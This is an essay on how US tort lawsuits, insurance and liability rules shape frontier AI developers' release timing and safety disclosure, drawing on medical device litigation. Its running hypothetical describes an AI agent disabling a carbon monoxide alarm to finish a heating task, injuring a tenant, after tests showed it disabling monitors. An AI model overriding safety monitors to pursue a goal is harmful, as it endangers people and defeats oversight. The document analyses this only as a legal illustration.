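# Lawsuits as a Brake on AI Development and Their Effect on Safety Disclosure

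## How a lawsuit reaches an AI developer

In the United States, a person harmed by someone else's carelessness or dangerous product can sue for compensation under tort law. Judges have mostly developed this law case by case, and it differs from state to state. It already applies, without any new AI statute, to frontier AI developers, the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. People who want these companies to slow down or take more care often see lawsuits as a way to pressure them, and there are two opposed predictions about what the lawsuits would do.

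The hopeful prediction is that a company that must pay for harm will look for dangers before it releases a system and delay the release until the system is safer. The August 2026 Axios article *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* makes roughly this case. The gloomy prediction is that the company will learn to hide what it knows by running fewer tests, writing less down and publishing less.

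Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, recommended tort law as a stopgap until regulation arrives, but also warned that fear of liability could discourage companies from investigating or documenting risks. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, later became somewhat more pessimistic about liability. In September 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* for regulating AI by building on tort law. Two years later, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan called liability on its own "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", because society depends so heavily on developers to discover what their systems might do.

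Both predictions start from litigation risk, meaning the harm a company expects from lawsuits through damages, settlements, legal fees, court orders, and lost time and reputation. These harms occur at different times, as the following imagined case shows.

### An injury and a complaint

Suppose a frontier AI developer releases a model that can operate software on its own. A landlord connects it to a building's control system and instructs it to cut the heating bill. The model switches off a ventilation fan in the boiler room. The carbon monoxide alarm keeps turning the fan back on, so the model disables the alarm, and a tenant upstairs suffers lasting brain damage. Suppose also that four months before release, one of the developer's safety researchers wrote a two-page report showing that in 3 of 200 simulated trials, the model had disabled a monitoring system that got in the way of its task.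 The developer added a line to the model's instructions telling it not to do that, then released the model.

The developer's costs begin before anyone files a lawsuit. Once it reasonably expects one, it must stop deleting relevant records, a duty called a litigation hold. This duty overrides the company's retention policy (its rules on how long it keeps each kind of record), which is awkward for a firm whose staff rely on chat channels that delete messages every month. Destroying or altering evidence that a company should have kept is called spoliation. If a company lets electronic records be lost in order to keep them from the other side, a federal judge may tell the jury to presume that the records were damaging to the company. Governments can also ask companies to preserve records. According to Axios, more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to keep documents about an incident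 involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The tenant then files a complaint, which states who did what and what the tenant wants from the court. It probably names the landlord as well as the developer. A federal court can hear the dispute if the parties live in different states and more than $75,000 is at stake; otherwise it goes to a state court. According to the U.S. Courts guide for journalists, a federal complaint is normally public from the start, and the defendant generally has 21 days to answer it. The developer therefore faces press coverage and legal bills long before anyone has proved anything.

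### What the tenant has to prove

The complaint will almost certainly allege negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. According to Ramakrishnan, it is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Developers owe a duty of care to everyone their activity foreseeably puts at risk, so it does not matter that the tenant never signed up for the product. To decide what reasonable care required, courts look at statutes, expert opinion and industry custom. Skipping a safety test that all its competitors run would therefore count against a developer, and complying with every regulation would be evidence of reasonable care but not conclusive proof.

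The tenant's lawyers would prefer strict liability, under which a defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it was careful. Courts apply it to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and rarely add to that list. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to add AI if they regard the technology as socially useful.

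Between the two sits product liability, the law on harm from defective products, which covers faulty manufacture, faulty design and failure to warn. People often describe it as strict, but van der Merwe and colleagues call it a mixture, with some rules that turn on fault and some that don't. Whether an AI model counts as a "product" at all is unsettled in American courts. Even if it does, the doctrine misses harm from systems that a company uses only internally, and harm from stolen models. (Europe has gone further: a directive that takes effect in December 2026 makes it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software.)

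Whichever theory the lawyers choose, they must show causation. This is harder in negligence, because the tenant has to connect the injury to the developer's carelessness as well as to its model. If the complaint is that the developer should have tested more, the tenant must show that more testing would have kept the alarm on. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar who favours strict liability for advanced AI, argues that the opacity of AI models may make that link difficult to establish. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have eased the burden in similar situations before. When a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, for instance, judges often let the jury presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. That seems a fair reading of the older cases, but it is uncertain whether judges will ease the burden as much in AI cases.

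The tenant must also show that the harm was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person in the developer's position could have anticipated that kind of harm. *Negligence Torts*, a textbook chapter from Virginia Commonwealth University, gives the example of a house painter whose bucket causes an accident involving the car parked below. If the car's owner has a heart attack over it, the painter probably isn't liable for the heart attack. Foreseeability matters especially when a third person contributes to the injury, because unforeseeable misuse by that person generally relieves the defendant of liability. The developer would want to argue that the landlord's recklessness was unforeseeable misuse.

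Here the tenant can use the two-page report to show that the developer had seen its model disable a safety monitor. Public statements work the same way. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that when AI companies acknowledge that people could seriously misuse their models, the acknowledgement helps make that misuse foreseeable.

Ignorance is not necessarily a good defence. A developer that released a model with no idea how it would behave can be negligent for that reason, and juries are unlikely to accept the argument that nobody could have known. Ramakrishnan looked for an AI developer that had answered a suit over dangerous model behaviour by calling the behaviour impossible to predict, and found none. Each had pointed to its precautions instead, and OpenAI, in one answer, cited its safety testing. So a company needs some record of having studied its risks in order to defend itself. The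 two-page report in the imagined case is dangerous to the developer because the developer responded with a one-line fix and then released the model. If it had blocked the model's access to alarm systems altogether, the report would be among its best evidence.

### The motion to dismiss, and discovery

Before answering the complaint, the developer can file a motion to dismiss. It may argue, among other things, that the complaint describes no wrong the law recognises, even if every word of it is true. This is a cheap way to end the case, since the company pays for some legal briefs and no engineer has to testify. The tenant's physical injury helps the claim survive such a motion. If the model had caused only financial loss or distress, the claim might well fail at this point, because negligence law protects against purely economic or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances.

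If the judge denies the motion, the case moves to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Under the federal rules, reproduced in the University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, a party may obtain any nonprivileged matter that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. Nearly all the searching falls on the developer, because the tenant has only a lease and some medical records, while the developer has test logs, drafts, chat messages and the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. The developer's researchers also spend days preparing for depositions, in which the other side's lawyers question them under oath. The search goes deeper in a negligence case, because a plaintiff who has to prove carelessness has more reason to examine how the company made its decisions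 than one with a strict liability claim.

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential requests for legal advice and the advice itself from disclosure, but not the underlying facts. Copying a lawyer on an email about a test that engineers ran for engineering reasons doesn't make the test privileged. Social media companies have fought over this boundary in court. The crime-fraud exception removes the privilege when a client used the legal advice to further a crime, a fraud or, in some courts, similar misconduct.

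A document handed to the tenant's lawyers may still be kept from the public. Judges commonly issue protective orders that keep discovery confidential when a party shows good cause, and Reagan (2012), in *Confidential Discovery*, a guide for federal judges, says that such orders "grease the wheels" of the process. Secrecy is harder to maintain once a party files the document with the court, because sealing it from the public usually requires a much stronger showing, according to a study of court decisions from U.S. Courts. The researcher's report might therefore stay in a confidential database for a year and become public when the tenant's lawyers attach it to a motion.

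Exposure of this kind may hurt a company more than the money it has to pay. Ramakrishnan cites research in which reputational harm deterred companies better than financial penalties did, but the two studies date from 1983 and 1993 and concern corporate offenders and criminal fraud, not product injuries.

### Settlement, trial and appeal

After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial because no important fact is in dispute. Most cases that survive this far settle. Federal courts closed 407,379 civil cases in the year to September 2025, and only 1,681 of them, or 0.4%, reached trial, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken* (2025). In 1990 the share was 4.3%. A large increase in filings explains part of the drop, but the number of trials also fell by more than four-fifths. These figures cover only federal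 courts, and many injury suits are heard in state courts. A settlement costs the developer money but limits publicity, since the terms often stay private.

If the tenant does go to trial, the jury decides whether the claims are more likely true than not. Compensatory damages then cover hospital bills, lost wages, and pain and suffering. Punitive damages are additional money meant to punish the defendant, and courts typically reserve them for a defendant who knew of a substantial danger and consciously disregarded it. Foreseeability requires only that the developer should have known of the danger, but for punitive damages the tenant's lawyers want proof that it actually knew, and the best place to find that proof is the company's own research. The report thus helps to establish liability and can also multiply the damages.

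Courts can also issue an injunction, an order to do something or to stop. A temporary restraining order lasts at most 14 days, while a permanent injunction has no time limit. An injunction could slow AI development more directly than damages. A developer that pays damages can keep its model on the market, and the payment changes the timing of the next release only if executives decide that it should. An injunction could take the model out of buildings within a day, though an injured tenant mostly needs money.

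The losing side can appeal. Appeal judges look mainly for legal errors and seldom disturb a jury's findings, so a developer that lost would argue that the trial judge misunderstood its duty of care or should have kept the report from the jury. It would pay more legal fees and usually have to post a bond during the appeal. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a tort claim can take several years, or even decades, to reach a final judgment. At the pace of AI development, the model in the case would be obsolete by then. The ruling could still matter, because if a state's highest court decides that AI models are products, trial courts in that state must follow that decision in later cases.

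### Many suits at once

A company that spends billions on computing can manage the expense of one tenant's lawsuit, but ten thousand such suits would be much harder to absorb. When similar suits are pending in several federal districts, a judicial panel can send them all to one judge for pretrial proceedings, an arrangement called multidistrict litigation. Each plaintiff keeps a separate case, unlike in a class action. These proceedings now cover more than half of all pending federal civil cases, according to HSF Kramer's *New mass tort procedural rules have taken effect* (2025), and a procedural rule specific to them took effect in December 2025. The largest, over Johnson & Johnson's talcum powder, had 68,914 suits pending in August 2026, according to the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *MDL Statistics Report* (2026).

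The judge usually picks a few "bellwether" cases for early trial so that both sides can see how juries respond to the evidence and estimate what the remaining cases are worth. Helland and Yun (2025), in *Estimating the Impact of Case Management in MDLs*, studied federal mass litigation from 1992 to 2017 and found that bellwether processes raised the resolution of cases by 13% to 25%. Resolution includes suits that plaintiffs dropped or judges dismissed, so the figure doesn't measure how much companies paid. Helland and Yun also describe why the number of claims grows. Once lawyers have paid for experts and discovery, an extra client costs them almost nothing, so they have little reason to screen out weak claims, and defendants will often pay a great deal to settle all the claims at once.

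The more people an AI system has harmed, the more an internal document about it can cost the developer in court. Discovery happens once, and every plaintiff can use the documents it produces, so a two-page report that would have helped one tenant's case becomes an exhibit in ten thousand cases.

### Four ways to respond

A developer that looks ahead to all this has four broad ways to lower the cost.

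- **Delay.** It holds the model back until 3 runs in 200 has become none in 20,000.
- **Silence.** It doesn't run the simulated trials, or runs them and has the researcher report by phone, or keeps the results out of anything it publishes.
- **Relocation.** It moves development or release to a country where it expects fewer suits, or lighter ones.
- **Safer design.** It builds the model so that it cannot touch an alarm, whatever the landlord tells it.

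A company can combine these responses. The developer in the example could block its model from accessing alarm systems, delay the release by three weeks to do it, and in the same month tell its researchers to stop putting failure rates in writing. An outsider would see the restriction and the delay, and would reasonably credit the threat of lawsuits with making the model safer. The responses can also work against each other, since a developer that has stopped measuring how often its model disables alarms has lost its main reason to delay its next release.

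## How expected damages enter the decision to release

If more work would make a model safer, a developer that expects lawsuits can delay release to reduce the damages it expects to pay. Each month of delay costs it that month's profit, so waiting is worthwhile as long as another month would reduce expected damages by more than the profit lost.

### The value of one more month

A little algebra makes the trade-off easier to see. Let H be the harm, in dollars, that the model would cause on average if the company released it today. Suppose that testing and repair remove a steady fraction of the remaining harm each month, so that after t months the expected harm is H·exp(−kt), where a larger k means faster progress. Let P be the profit the company loses for each month it waits, and L the share of the harm that it expects to pay for. Waiting slightly longer saves the company L·k·H·exp(−kt) a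 month and costs it P a month. Setting the two equal gives the best delay:

t = (1/k) · ln(L·k·H / P)

If the result is negative, the company does best to release at once.

In an invented example, H is $4 billion, P is $200 million a month, and k is 0.25 a month, so each month of work removes about 22% of the remaining harm. A company that expects to pay for all the harm (L = 1) waits 6.4 months, by which time the expected harm has fallen to $800 million. If it expects to pay for 40%, it waits 2.8 months and releases the model with $2 billion of expected harm remaining. At 20%, delay initially saves damages only as fast as it loses profit, so the company releases immediately, as it would with no liability.

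So far the $4 billion could consist of many moderate injuries. If it is instead a 1% chance of a single disaster costing $400 billion, the expected harm is the same, but if the company could raise only $50 billion by selling everything it owns, it will never pay more than that. L is then 50/400, or 0.125, and the company no longer delays the release. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem, in which a company that cannot pay for a harm has too little reason to prevent it. The problem is worse when safety work makes a disaster smaller instead of less likely. Cutting the damage from $400 billion to $200 billion would save this company nothing, because it would go bankrupt either way.

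### Why a company expects to pay less than the full harm

Ordinary litigation lowers L too. Some victims can't prove that the model caused their injury, and some never find out that a model was involved. If a faulty model costs ten million people $40 each, the harm is $400 million, but hardly any of them will hire a lawyer. Those who do sue often settle for less than a jury might have awarded, because they need the money and can't risk losing. Payment also comes late, and at a 10% discount rate, a dollar paid in five years costs the company 62 cents today.

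These reductions multiply. If only half the harm leads to a successful claim, and the victims settle for 80% of its value five years later, L is about 0.25 and the company in the example delays by less than four weeks. Legal fees and bad publicity increase the company's expected costs. Juries might too, since the economist Kip Viscusi has argued that they tend to be harsher about new kinds of risk.

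Bankruptcy matters more for some developers than for others. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which AI companies could absorb a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for any one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Several startups could not, and for OpenAI and Anthropic it depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster. Both have grown a great deal since, so a $20 billion judgment would be easier for them to absorb today, though a $400 billion one would still be hard. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risk, was surprised to conclude that bankruptcy was not the industry's biggest problem. Trout's gut feeling was that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep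 $20 billion in cash for accidents, because the race for market share matters more to them.

### What rivals do to the calculation

Competition shortens the delay by raising P, the amount a developer loses for each month it waits. A developer with no close competitor loses only that month's profit, but one with a rival about to launch may also permanently lose customers. If that raises P from $200 million to $500 million, the delay falls from 6.4 months to 2.8, even for a company that expects to pay for all the harm. At $1 billion a month, the delay is zero.

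Much of that extra loss isn't a loss to society, since the customers still get a product from somebody else. The company therefore counts a cost of waiting that the public doesn't bear, and ordinary compensation can't correct for it. *Innovation, Tort Law, and Competition* (Baumann and Heine, 2013) concludes that competitive pressure in innovation races generally leads firms to launch too early, and that courts may need to award punitive damages to offset it. This argument for punitive damages doesn't depend on malice. In the example, a company that loses $500 million a month would wait the original 6.4 months only if it expected to pay $2.50 for each dollar of harm.

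The prospect of a larger catastrophe may not make developers delay release without pressure from the courts, even though their executives would suffer too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two developers racing to build artificial general intelligence, where the loser gets almost nothing and a catastrophe hurts both, whoever causes it. Each developer compares releasing first with letting the other release first. The harm from a catastrophe is the same in both cases, so increasing it doesn't make either developer wait. Liability does change the comparison if it falls only on the developer that released. Tan finds that this liability has to equal the harm to both developers, and that they would need to post the money before release. The result depends heavily on the assumption that second place is worth almost nothing, which is much less true of today's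 chatbot market than of the race Tan models.

### Delay without safety

The formula treats the speed of safety work as given, but a real company decides how much to spend on it, and liability affects that decision too. *Smart Products* (Dawid and Muehlheusser, 2020) models this decision for a single company developing self-driving cars, using figures mostly from the American car market. The company chooses its safety spending, launch date and prices. It must pay a fixed share of the cost of every accident, whether or not the company was careless.

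A larger share delayed the launch and reduced safety spending in the early years, but made the cars safer in the long run. Early spending fell because the company expected to sell fewer cars, and to sell them later, so it had less to gain from making each one safer. At 29%, the highest share at which the company would develop the cars, they took 20 years to become safer than cars developed with no liability.

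A negligence rule worked better. The company paid full damages until its cars met a safety standard and nothing afterwards, so it hurried to meet the standard. Total welfare was highest when the standard allowed a launch at roughly 8.5 accidents a year per 100 cars. With no liability, the company launched at 12, while the rate for ordinary cars was 7.4. Launching cars slightly more dangerous than the ones they replaced raised total welfare in the model because it brought the much safer later versions forward.

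We can infer little about AI from the 29% threshold, because the modelled company has no rivals, its average accident costs about $39,000, and buyers pay less for dangerous cars. That price pressure is weaker when the victim did not buy the product, like the tenant in the imagined case. The warning about early safety spending applies better to AI. A company can respond to liability by postponing a project and underfunding it, and an outsider who looked only at the release date would think the law was working.

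### Strict liability and punitive damages, or negligence

Gabriel Weil's proposal is meant to bring L back up to 1 for disasters that no company could pay for. Under it, courts would treat the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, so that strict liability applies. Juries could also award punitive damages in smaller cases where the same behaviour could have caused an uninsurable disaster, without the usual proof that the defendant knowingly disregarded a danger.

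The company with a 1% chance of causing a $400 billion disaster can pay only $50 billion of it, so its calculations leave out $3.5 billion of expected harm (1% of the other $350 billion). Suppose it also expects its model to cause ten smaller accidents, all from the same tendency to disable whatever gets in its way. If each accident brought $350 million in punitive damages, the company would expect to pay the missing $3.5 billion while still solvent, and it would wait about as long as a company that expected to pay for everything.

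This works only if the precautions that prevent small accidents also prevent the disaster. A developer might stop its model from touching alarms without fixing the underlying tendency, which would end the punitive awards but hardly reduce the larger risk. Weil would make the award depend on how closely the two risks move together, but a jury would then have to estimate something that AI researchers disagree about. The Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable, and a $350 million award for a $5 million injury is seventy times. The Court has also allowed judges to weigh the harm that was likely to result as well as the harm that did, which gives Weil's proposal some support. I would not expect a trial judge to be the first to apply that rule on this scale without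 a statute.

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability, partly because a developer collects only some of the benefit its model creates. If each month of delay costs the company $200 million and users another $300 million, the best delay for society is 2.8 months, but a strictly liable company that pays for all the harm waits 6.4 months. Under negligence, a court can count the users' benefits when it decides how much testing was reasonable.

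Negligence also works better than strict liability when a company can't pay the full damages, provided the court sets an achievable standard. The company with $50 billion and the 1% risk has an expected payout of $500 million, and under strict liability it releases immediately. If a court would regard two months of testing as reasonable care, the company can spend $400 million on waiting and owe nothing, so it waits. A six-month standard would cost it $1.2 billion, so it would ignore the standard and accept the expected payout.

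Weil objects that courts in negligence cases tend to ask whether the developer skipped some identifiable precaution, and seldom whether it should have released such a system at all. To fix part of this, Ramakrishnan proposes a "malfunction doctrine" borrowed from product liability. If a model did something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a human did it, or that plainly defied legitimate expectations of safety, the victim could go before a jury without further proof of carelessness. The tenant, for example, would not need the two-page report. Ramakrishnan would also let people recover for some economic and emotional injuries that negligence law now mostly ignores. Both changes would raise L.

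The two scholars also disagree about how their rules would affect candour. Under strict liability, a victim has less need for a company's internal research, but the company also loses its reason to record careful testing, because the record could no longer serve as a defence and could still help a victim prove causation. Ramakrishnan considers this a drawback of strict liability and thinks no liability rule fully solves the problem, so *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* ends by calling for regulation before release.

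### The case against relying on lawsuits

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who later worked in the White House, objects to the whole approach in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. He argues that American software thrived because developers could disclaim responsibility in their contracts, and that tort liability could bring this dynamism "to a dramatic halt". His other examples of industries that grew while shielded from liability include rocket launches, COVID vaccines and social media. The first two are weaker evidence than they look, because rocket companies need a federal licence and normally have to insure against claims by the public, and vaccine makers had to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration. Social media is a better example, because Congress shielded websites from liability for their users' posts without creating a safety regulator instead.

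Ball would prefer contracts, perhaps ones that AI systems negotiate for each customer, to what the essay calls the "casino dynamics" of tort. A hospital and a florist would get different terms, and AI companies would get protection from lawsuits in return. This is sensible for customers who can bargain. A reader commented that the essay misses the main question, which is what a careless developer owes an injured person with whom it has no contract. Ball does suggest that contracts could include compensation for bystanders, but the bystanders would have no part in setting the amount.

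Ball is closer to the other side on catastrophes than the rest of the essay suggests. Ball thinks liability only weakly encourages companies to prevent them, since managers tend to put such extreme losses out of mind. This adds a psychological factor to the judgment-proof problem. Weil's punitive damages address it directly by turning a remote loss into a series of payments. Ball suggests protecting companies that meet agreed standards from lawsuits, and setting up a collective insurance scheme like the nuclear industry's.

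AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) makes the more practical objection that judges without technical training could shape the industry by accident, that fifty states could produce fifty sets of rules, and that small developers would struggle to follow them all. It concludes that relying heavily on tort law may be premature. This is a fair criticism of making lawsuits the main form of AI regulation, but a less persuasive reason to postpone liability, because negligence law already applies and injured people are already suing. Postponing liability would require a statute that took away their claims, and someone would have to decide what they got in exchange.

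### Insurance as a price paid in advance

Many of the things that lower L happen after the harm, such as the company running out of money or the case taking years. Insurance can bring the cost forward, because an insurer estimates the risk and charges a premium before anything goes wrong. If the insurer charges less for a model that has had three more months of testing, the saving appears in this year's budget, where executives will notice it.

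Insurance also gives the company a reason to take less care, because the insurer will pay for the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers counter it by leaving part of each loss with the customer, inspecting its safety practices, and refusing to cover companies that won't meet their conditions. Trout argues that for AI catastrophes these efforts could do more good than the moral hazard does harm, but only if governments required developers to carry insurance and encouraged one specialised insurer to provide it, preferably one that the developers own jointly.

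The amount of insurance available is a serious limit. If the company with $50 billion bought another $20 billion of cover, it could pay $70 billion of a $400 billion disaster. L would rise to 0.175, still below the 0.2 at which waiting becomes the better choice. Insuring the rest would take about $330 billion, or 30% of the $1.1 trillion that Trout gives as the surplus of the entire American property and casualty insurance industry.

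Insurers are meanwhile starting to exclude AI risk. Until recently most business policies didn't mention AI, and so covered it by default. In January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard policy forms for American insurers introduced an optional clause, CG4047, for general liability policies. According to Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, the clause excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, defined broadly enough to include most systems that produce text, images or code. Insurers fear that one faulty system will produce thousands of identical claims at once, and they have little loss history to base prices on. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that exclusions are spreading through professional liability policies as well. Catastrophes were mostly uncovered already, since existing policies almost always exclude war-like acts,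 nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, as Trout points out.

If the landlord's policy contained the new clause, the insurer could refuse to pay for the tenant's injury, and the tenant's lawyers would have more reason to pursue the developer. Customers may also hesitate to use AI they can't insure. Allen (2026) warns of this hesitation in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Someone who wants AI to slow down might welcome it. But a blanket exclusion applies equally to carefully tested and recklessly built models, so it slows sales without giving any developer a reason to test more.

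AI developers also have trouble buying insurance. Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, wrote in Tufts Now in May 2026 that the largest AI companies can't get as much as they want, and that some have considered setting aside investors' money instead. Anthropic has told prospective shareholders that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). A company that insures itself has no outside insurer that might examine its safety work, and it can pay damages only from its own money.

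Cyber insurance offers some hope that the AI insurance market will mature. Wolff describes how cyber cover became easier to buy as incidents accumulated and insurers learned from them, though AI is changing faster and the data are poorer. Insurers need to know about failures to price them, so they have an interest in disclosure that defendants don't share. But insurers also pay the claims, and Trout cites critics of regulation by insurance who have found insurers encouraging customers to escape liability by ticking boxes or hiding information.

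## What past litigation did to the pace of new products

The formula for the best release date treats a lawsuit as a future cost that a company can reduce by working on safety. Other industries have faced expensive lawsuits for decades, so economists can check whether companies behave that way. Most of the evidence gathered since 1990 comes from medical devices. On average, it contradicts the Harvard business professor Michael Porter's claim that year that American product liability was "so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation". Campaigners for limits on lawsuits have made the same argument ever since. But the evidence also shows that lawsuits can delay new products for years and drive away the companies that supply a product's materials.

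### Companies that expect lawsuits

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, studied large American manufacturers in the mid-1980s and measured their exposure to liability by the cost of their liability insurance. At the average level of exposure, liability costs raised research spending as a share of sales by 15%, so a manufacturer that would otherwise have spent 4% of its sales on research spent about 4.6%. The effect on innovation turned negative only where liability costs were very high. The extra money went more into designing products than into improving manufacturing methods, which makes sense because courts at the time were increasingly willing to find a product's design defective.

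The study's weakness is that it compares different companies instead of following the same ones as their exposure changed. Inventive companies may pay more for insurance because new products are riskier, in which case some of the 15% reflects research raising liability costs rather than the reverse.

Changes in the law give a cleaner test of how liability affects invention. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2016), the first of several studies of medical devices by Alberto Galasso of the University of Toronto and Hong Luo of Harvard Business School, compared American states between 1985 and 2005, when some of them capped the damages that injured patients could collect for pain and suffering. The caps mostly protected doctors. Patenting of medical instruments fell by about 14% where caps were in force, mostly after a lag of five years, whereas it should have risen if liability discourages invention.

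The explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits buy equipment that makes lawsuits less likely. Suppose an established surgical tool brings the average patient $100,000 of benefit and has a 10% chance of a bad outcome, while a new tool brings $98,000 and has a 4% chance. If a bad outcome costs the surgeon an expected $50,000 in claims, time and reputation, the old tool is worth $95,000 to the surgeon and the new one $96,000, so the surgeon buys the new one. If a cap cuts that cost to $20,000, the old tool is worth $98,000 and the new one $97,200, so the surgeon keeps the old one and the inventor of the safer tool loses a sale. Caps also make surgeons more willing to use risky tools with large benefits, which encourages other inventors. The 14% fall implies that defensive buying had the larger effect.

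The details fit this explanation. Patenting fell most in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics, and hardly at all in dentistry and optics. Caps had no effect on patenting of measuring instruments with no medical use. They also didn't change the number of patents that later inventors cited most or least, so the inventions that disappeared were mostly of middling value. Some of them would probably have protected doctors more than patients.

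But patents record inventions, many of which never reach the market. Evidence about product launches has to come from companies that were already in court.

### Companies in the middle of a lawsuit

In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. They divided devices into 2,089 narrow types and recorded, for each year, whether each company applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new device of each type. They matched these applications to 37 federal mass litigations, which contained 215,483 individual suits against 16 of the companies.

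Companies that faced litigation over a type of device filed an application for that type in 37% of the years without litigation. During litigation, that share fell by about 15 percentage points, or 40%. The litigation lasted about seven years on average, so a typical defendant would have filed in one or two of those years instead of two or three. Filings returned to normal from about the second year after the litigation ended.

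The slowdown was limited to the type of device in dispute. A company fighting suits over one kind of hip joint introduced other kinds of hip implant at its usual rate and became slightly more active elsewhere in orthopaedics. Competitors that had not been sued also filed less for the disputed type of device, but their decline was smaller. Defendants' patenting did not slow, and the share of their patents that dealt with safety rose by 1.7 percentage points during litigation, compared with an overall share of 6.6%.

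Companies seem to have kept inventing but held back the resulting products. One reason is that if engineers make a hip joint safer during a lawsuit, the plaintiffs' lawyers may use the change to argue that the old joint was defective. States differ in how far they allow this, but lawyers advise companies to think carefully before redesigning a product during litigation, and people in the industry told Galasso and Luo that the worry was real. The timing of filings supports this explanation, since they dropped soon after the litigation began and stayed low until it ended, however long that took. If companies had only needed time to develop safer devices, filings should have recovered before the end of the longest litigations.

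The result of the case mattered little, so a company could lose years of launches to a case it went on to win. Defendants won in court in about a fifth of cases and lost in 8%, and the drop in filings in either group was not reliably different from the drop in the other cases.

This kind of delay serves safety poorly because, unless the company recalls the old device, patients may keep receiving it while the improved version is held up. In the formula, a company delays to remove more of the harm, but some of the delay here had nothing to do with removing harm and may have added to it.

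Newer devices did look safer. The share of problem reports to the FDA that involved injury or death was 21 percentage points lower for devices introduced during litigation than for those introduced before it, and 47 points lower for those introduced after it. But Galasso and Luo had no data on how many patients used each device, so they could not calculate how often a device hurt someone. Doctors may also have stopped using these types of device on their sickest patients, which would make the newer devices look safer than they were.

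In the policy brief *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2009), the law professors Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell doubted that product liability improves safety much. They concluded that researchers had found no significant improvement, perhaps because companies already fear regulators and lost sales. The device study is evidence against that view, but it lacks data on patients and so does not refute it.

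The 40% estimate also calls for some caution. Only 28 of the 2,089 device types were ever in litigation, and a badly designed device could cause both the lawsuits and the drop in launches. To account for bad design, Galasso and Luo controlled for injury reports and recalls, and the result held. But the estimate fell by half and became statistically weaker when they compared each device only with its closest technical relatives.

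The Supreme Court's ruling in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) allowed another test of how litigation affects new products. The Court held that federal law overrides, or preempts, many state liability claims over devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review. Litigation over those devices fell, and the remaining suits no longer had a measurable effect on launches. Galasso and Luo suggest that these suits concerned faulty manufacture more than faulty design. A company can fix a manufacturing fault without changing its product, but a dispute about design also casts doubt on the company's next design.

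They also used the ruling to separate the effect of litigation from other influences. They estimated that litigation lowered the chance of filing by 141 percentage points, which is impossible because a chance can't fall by more than 100. A similar check, based on injury reports that the FDA had kept from the public, also showed a fall, but again an impossibly large one. The direction of the effect is therefore more believable than its size, and the 40% from the simpler comparison is the more sensible number to use.

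### Suppliers with little to gain

Viscusi and Moore found that liability reduces innovation once its cost is high enough. The clearest example comes from companies that sold raw materials to device makers.

In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. Its implants began to break up inside patients, and in June 1990 it filed for bankruptcy. With Vitek bankrupt, more than 1,600 people sued DuPont, one of the largest chemical companies in the world, which had sold Vitek the polymer for the implants. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and the company's total revenue from the implants was a few thousand dollars. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million. Meanwhile, patients with silicone breast implants were suing the companies that supplied the silicone.

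*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019; journal version 2022) traces how suppliers then left the implant market. DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning had withdrawn by 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, and gave fear of lawsuits as the main reason. Leaving cost them almost nothing, because the implant market was worth only 0.005% of what polymers earned in other industries.

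A simple model shows why the suppliers left instead of charging more. Suppose that the most any implant maker would pay for a unit of polymer is $100, that the others' limits are spread evenly from there down to zero, and that the polymer costs almost nothing to make. With no risk of lawsuits, the supplier earns the most by charging $50, and half the implant makers buy. If each unit brings an expected $60 in legal costs, the most profitable price rises to $80 and only a fifth of them buy. Once the expected legal cost passes $100, the supplier can't make a profit at any price and leaves, even though the implants might be worth far more than $100 to the patients who need them.

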